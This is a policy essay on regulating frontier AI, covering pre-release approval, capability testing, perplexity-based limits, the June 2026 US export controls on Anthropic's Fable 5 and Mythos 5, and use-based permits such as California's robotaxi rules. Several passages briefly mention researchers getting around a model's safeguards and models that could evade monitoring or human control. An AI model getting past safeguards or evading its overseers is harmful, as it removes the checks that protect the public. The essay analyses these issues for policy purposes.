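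American drug regulation developed over decades. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. In 1938, a year after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required a safety review before sale. It added a requirement for proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could likewise start with reporting requirements and improve their tests as they learn. They acknowledge a serious flaw in this approach, which is that the worst AI disasters might be much harder to recover from than the one in 1937. That is a reason to have stricter rules in place before the first one happens.

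## Approving AI models before release

To approve AI models as it approves drugs, a government would have to define the model, require tests of its capabilities and safeguards, set a pass mark, name someone to make the decision and say what happens when the model changes. Each of these steps is harder for a general-purpose model than for a drug.

### Deciding what the model is

A regulator can identify a set of weights exactly by computing a short digital fingerprint from the file. But the fingerprint changes when a developer alters a single parameter, even if the risk is unchanged, and stays the same when the developer connects the model to a web browser, which may affect the risk a great deal.

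One product name can also cover several models and configurations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from June 2026, came as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, and Sol had a mode that delegated work to several agents. An approval for "GPT-5.6" would have to specify which of these it covered. Testing Sol with its normal safeguards would reveal little about what someone could do with the relaxed version.

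Fine-tuning causes a similar problem, because a customer can change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI took such changes into account. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the order's main definition included models that someone could easily modify to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, even if the developer supplied them with safeguards. That standard is sensible for weights that anyone can download, but harsh for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where customers can't remove the safeguards. A fairer rule might be to test each model in the most dangerous form that someone outside the company could realistically obtain.

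### What tests can show

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how often it succeeds. Success proves that the model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the testers may have given poor instructions or made too few attempts. If a model completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who try 100 times have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who runs 5,000 attempts is almost certain to get at least one.

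Tests can also measure the wrong part of a task. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses an OpenAI study of whether language models give people better access to information about biological threats than the internet does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison a big improvement on earlier studies. But the study didn't examine whether AI would help with the laboratory, reagents and equipment that an attacker also needs.

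Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities, because a model with a dangerous capability may be safe to offer if it reliably refuses to use that capability. Red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers, try to get past the refusals, filters and account checks. OpenAI reported spending several weeks attacking and strengthening the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone might still find a new way around a model's safeguards a week after approval, so an approval based on them would have to require the developer to keep monitoring for misuse and fixing weaknesses.

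If a developer must get approval after a dangerous finding, it has a reason to run easy tests or stop testing early. A duty to report such findings creates the same incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that built the best possible hacking system from its own model might discover a danger it couldn't fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model despite knowing about the danger. They recommend that outsiders lead this kind of testing.

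### Pass marks, decisions and updates

China's 2024 technical standard for public chatbots sets numerical pass marks. In sample tests, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. These figures mostly measure how well a chatbot follows content rules, many of them political, so they were much easier to set than a limit on danger would be.

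A model's score on a hacking test is hard to turn into a decision about its release, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or criminals exploit them. The same score might justify refusing the release, delaying it for a month or giving defenders early access.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour measuring a release's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what criminals can already do with existing models and other tools. In earlier work with a larger group, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated vulnerability detection but substantial for fake intimate images. The finding on vulnerabilities predates 2025, and AI systems have since become far better at hacking, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison often. It would also need a fixed limit on risk, to prevent the gradual drift that occurred with metal hips.

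It is not obvious who should decide whether to approve a model. The developer wants to sell it, and an agency may lack the staff to check the developer's evidence. A legislature and an agency can at least share the task of defining which models need approval, with the legislature describing the category in a statute and the agency setting the numerical thresholds. *Legal Considerations* notes that agencies can update a definition more easily than legislators can, but that courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that wouldn't apply to a statute.

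Approvals would also go out of date quickly. If a developer updated a model every week and each review took a month, about four reviews of the same product would be under way at any time. Requiring new tests after certain events, such as substantial further training or the addition of a powerful tool, would be more practical. Approvals would also need to expire, because users can find new ways to get dangerous results from weights that haven't changed.

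### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that with a few exceptions nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Disinformation is similar, since a person can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, have to be outside the model.

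Engineers have usually judged whether a system is safe for a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models is mostly about "upstream" safety, which includes whether a model, whatever its application, could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

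Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong to the model and others to the wider system or the setting in which people use it, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions. They agree that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents.

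The phishing example shows that a model often can't distinguish a good purpose from a bad one, but some models are more useful to criminals than others. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing email, while very few models can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended operating system. A regulator can learn something important by testing the model alone, because a model that lacks this ability can't supply it in any setting. If the model has the ability, the harm still depends on who gets access and how quickly defenders repair the flaw.

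Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations allow for such tests. They want red teams to find out what attackers could do with the latest models, so that defenders have time to prepare. The main difference from an approval is that the results would be given to defenders rather than used to decide whether the company may release the model.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government adopted a similar idea for AI models' hacking abilities. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

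The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public may wait longer. During this time, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A separate clearinghouse coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

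The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission to develop or release a model. It also sets no pass mark. A high score brings a model into the framework, but the order gives officials no power to reject the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form", but also describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

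Developers can't train a model to pass classified tests. Government testing also partly solves the problem of companies that prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities in their models, although a company can still decline to take part. But outside researchers can't check how good the tests are. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework.

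### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

The US government asked OpenAI for a restricted release before the framework was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

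OpenAI agreed. The next day it released a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and said it hoped to release the models broadly within weeks. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI announced that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Telling the government who the customers are is a form of reporting, whereas what Altman described is much closer to a licence, because officials could refuse a customer.

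OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier in June, a government order had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. After seeing that happen to a competitor, OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse a request.

In late July the government was close to finishing the framework, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

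Conner's phrase "de facto licensing" can fit even though the terms are secret, because it describes what happens in practice. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without a reply from the government, so it didn't need a true licence, but it gave access only to customers the government had approved.

Because the criteria are secret, developers who haven't seen them can't prepare for them, and competitors can't check whether the government treats everyone alike. A company that agrees to an informal request may also have no official decision to challenge in court. An explicit approval law, such as the MONITOR Act proposed in the Senate, would be formally stricter but could be fairer to companies, because they would know what they had to prove.

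### The EU's duties without prior approval

The EU, by contrast, sets detailed published duties but doesn't require approval. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for some open-source models, must write technical documentation, which the Commission can request, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks from its development, release and use. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

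None of these duties requires an official to agree before the model goes on sale. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the European Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, but they don't have to wait for the Commission to accept the report. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

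In June 2026, the AI Act did not require OpenAI to get an official's approval before releasing a model in Europe. In the United States, OpenAI sought approval for each customer, although no statute required it. The European approach avoids delaying safe models while officials study them. But it relies on the developer's judgement when a model first becomes available, and a mistake then may be impossible to reverse if the developer has published the weights.

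### How perplexity works

Neither system has a published number beyond which a model is too capable to build or release. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could be set in terms of perplexity.

To calculate it, a tester shows the model text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The tester then takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

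**log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N**

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token and *N* is the number of tokens. For example, a model might predict four words of a sentence like this:

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| bank | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| refused | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| him | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The log-perplexity is the average of the last column, about 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely words. Log-perplexity is the "loss" in the scaling laws described earlier, and lower is better.

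OpenAI measured its models on a private set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

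### The proposed limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under his proposal, developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. But Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

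A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because more efficient training doesn't weaken it. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop as a model approached the limit.

There may be little time to agree on a limit or improve monitoring. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one.

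The recent rate may not last, though. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

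Other measures of progress don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from a note METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as longer reasoning, and the perplexity score doesn't measure that gain. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

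### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, which now provides much of its ability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

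In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. Companies that reached the limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown could be smaller.

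Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their perplexity scores worse without making the models any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same objection and notes that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one token in 100 contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a millionth of its normal probability. That would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.14, for example from 0.70 to 0.84. Auditors could catch such an obvious trick, but subtler changes to the training data might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

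Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their scores. Mowshowitz points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, their losses per token will be 0.80 and 0.64. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

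Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train, then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

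Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and the proposal mentions "other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the argument suggests. Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss, along with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful as part of a larger set of rules. The harder problem may be deciding when a company should be allowed to cross a limit, because there is no agreed test of whether people understand a model well enough.

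## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

A government can take an AI model off the market without an approval system. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did this to two of Anthropic's models with a letter under export-control law, which normally governs goods, software and technical information that leave the country.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of organisations for use in defending computer systems.

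On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the government then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

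The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That term covers almost everyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

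Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian student in Boston from an American one. Anthropic could have asked for passports, but it could not have checked them for hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

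On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

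### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on social media. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

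Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

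Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although the company ran the tests itself. The bypass could still have been a sign of a wider weakness. That would have been much more serious, because Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. However, Anthropic also says thousands of hours of testing before the release found no general way past Fable 5's safeguards.

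Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that the government had evaluated the risk itself rather than acting on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide restriction.

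To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick attributing the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filter or the promises mattered more.

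### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Exporters can usually check published rules on their product, destination and customer to see whether they need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect without public consultation. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). These letters usually concern specific customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic applied worldwide.

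Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, for example, the law treats this as an export to France.

The government didn't publish the letter, so early commentators guessed at its legal basis. Just Security, for example, pointed to Commerce's authority over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two other provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export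 Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision is a poor fit for an order that also covered civilians from allied countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using this ground for a worldwide requirement was unprecedented. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can open accounts through people of any nationality, but those people could include Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

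### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter treated access to a model as an export, which is the most doubtful part of its legal reasoning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights. An employee who gets a copy of them has the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, because they only send prompts to a server and get answers back.

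BIS has traditionally treated this kind of exchange as a service. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation, so access might eventually give away much of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

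The government could also argue that some outputs are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for an attack might qualify, but an ordinary answer such as a recipe wouldn't. This argument might justify requiring a licence for certain answers, but the order restricted the models as a whole.

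In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown sees this as a sign that current law doesn't cover it. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. Still, the order's legal basis was probably strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom may have been needed to fix the safeguards, and much weaker for foreign customers.

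Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the question. The withdrawal removed most of the reason for a court to decide it.

### Criticism of the process

Kessler told the House hearing that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters. An application to ship one sensitive machine may therefore face more scrutiny than an order that shuts down a product worldwide.

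Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked, in a letter of 18 June, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restrictions.

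Because Commerce published no criteria, it was also hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These facts don't prove that Commerce acted for political reasons, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

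The shutdown hurt people the government presumably wanted to help. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The shutdown also reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

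The strongest defence of the process is its speed. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, months of consultation would have given attackers time to use it. But a law could allow an immediate order that expires unless the government publishes its reasons within, say, two weeks. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

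### A rule about models, persons and deployment

Lutnick's order combined control over models, people and deployment. It named two models, but applied according to the nationality of their users. Because Anthropic couldn't distinguish users by nationality, the order in practice stopped the deployment altogether.

This combination made the rule much broader in practice than as written. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are foreign, and two of the users are attackers, one American and one foreign. A perfectly enforced nationality rule would block the foreign attacker and 599 harmless foreigners, but not the American attacker. A complete shutdown would block both attackers and all 998 harmless users. A blocked attacker could switch to another model, so the benefit depends on the blocked model's marginal risk.

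Naming the models made clear what the order covered, but gave other developers no threshold to compare their own models with. Kessler seemed to think the uncertainty was useful, since he told the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's voluntary review process.

Compliance was exceptionally fast. Anthropic controlled access to both models and shut them down less than five hours after the letter arrived.

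### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States had tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s it regulated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one by trial and error in eight days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

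The government relaxed the controls in stages, and from January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products of any strength after a technical review. By then, foreigners could easily get strong encryption elsewhere. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect customers' card details. In May 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges also ruled that the controls' restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated freedom of speech.

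The weak encryption made for export caused problems long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on its short keys. Americans were vulnerable too, although the government had never limited the encryption they could use at home.

Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because nobody could switch off encryption software once it was on the internet, whereas Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in an evening. A single skilled programmer could also write strong encryption software, but very few companies can train a model as capable as Mythos 5. Export controls on a frontier model could therefore delay foreign access for longer than controls on encryption could, but they would lose much of their value once foreign developers caught up.

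### Controlling weights but not access

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a narrower approach. It would have required licences to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except weights that their developers had published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Developers could have worked out in advance whether the rule covered them, though it wouldn't have stopped Fable 5 from answering foreigners' questions.

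China proposed a similar distinction on 16 October 2026. Its draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply if a company deployed a restricted model overseas, but not if foreigners used it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

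| Rule | What it covers | Does a foreigner's remote use need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US model-weight rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights of certain models above 10^26 operations | No |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models | Yes |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | 23 AI technologies, unless already public | No |

Under China's draft, a developer wouldn't have to check the nationality of everyone who sent a prompt. That would make the rule far easier to follow, and the rule would suit a government that mainly wants to keep valuable technology at home. It would do little about the danger that worried American officials in June, because someone can misuse a model through a website without having its weights. It also wouldn't fully protect the technology, because foreign companies could still use the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek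 and other foreign developers of doing this with its models.

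## Permits for particular uses and deployments

Lutnick's order stopped people from using Fable 5 to plan a holiday as well as to attack a network. A government that regulates particular uses can allow uses like holiday planning freely and require permission, evidence or a warning only for risky ones, such as driving a car or choosing whom to hire.

### The case for regulating use

In 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an article headlined *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, had already criticized the EU for "tunnel vision" about general-purpose models and for neglecting how companies deploy AI in high-risk settings. In 2024 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the creator of a model can't guarantee that nobody will ever do harm with it, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator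 can (quoted in Willison, 2024). He expected that if makers of such tools were liable for harm, only big companies with large legal teams would be able to build them.

Most harm from AI happens when someone uses it, and the same error can be trivial in one use and deadly in another. Suppose a model misreads one document in 200. Someone who uses it to summarise restaurant reviews will hardly notice. A hospital that uses it to copy 400 medication lists a day will get about two of them wrong. The hospital can have a pharmacist check each list, but the developer may not know the hospital is using the model this way.

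Fake product reviews, like phishing emails, are wrong only because of their context. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including those written with AI.

Supporters also point out that regulators already exist for most risky uses. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still limits what an AI tool may do with patients' data. A new AI agency would have to learn what a hospital regulator already knows, such as what a dangerous medication error looks like.

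This argument is strongest where one regulator is clearly responsible and a known business makes the decision. It is weaker for a single AI agent that books travel, moves money and writes software, and for criminals, who won't apply for a permit.

### Driverless cars in California

California has one of the strictest permit systems for any use of AI. Under the rules that applied to the robotaxi company Cruise, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits in three stages:

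1. **Testing with a driver.** A trained person sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company must certify that the car can drive itself under stated conditions, keep a communication link with it, notify local authorities, and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with it.
3. **Deployment.** The company can offer the cars to the public, but only on the kinds of road and in the conditions that its permit covers.

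A company that wanted to carry paying passengers also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Companies had to report collisions within ten days. During testing, they also had to report each year how often the software handed back control or a safety driver took over. Those figures are hard to compare between companies, because one that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer handovers than one that tests in central San Francisco.

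On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

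The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it themselves, even though connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

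The suspension was much more precise than the order against Anthropic. It applied only to Cruise, so Waymo's cars stayed on the road, and Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The three stages made this possible, because the DMV could send Cruise back to an earlier one. It also helped that a robotaxi does a single task, operates in public and belongs to a company that officials can find.

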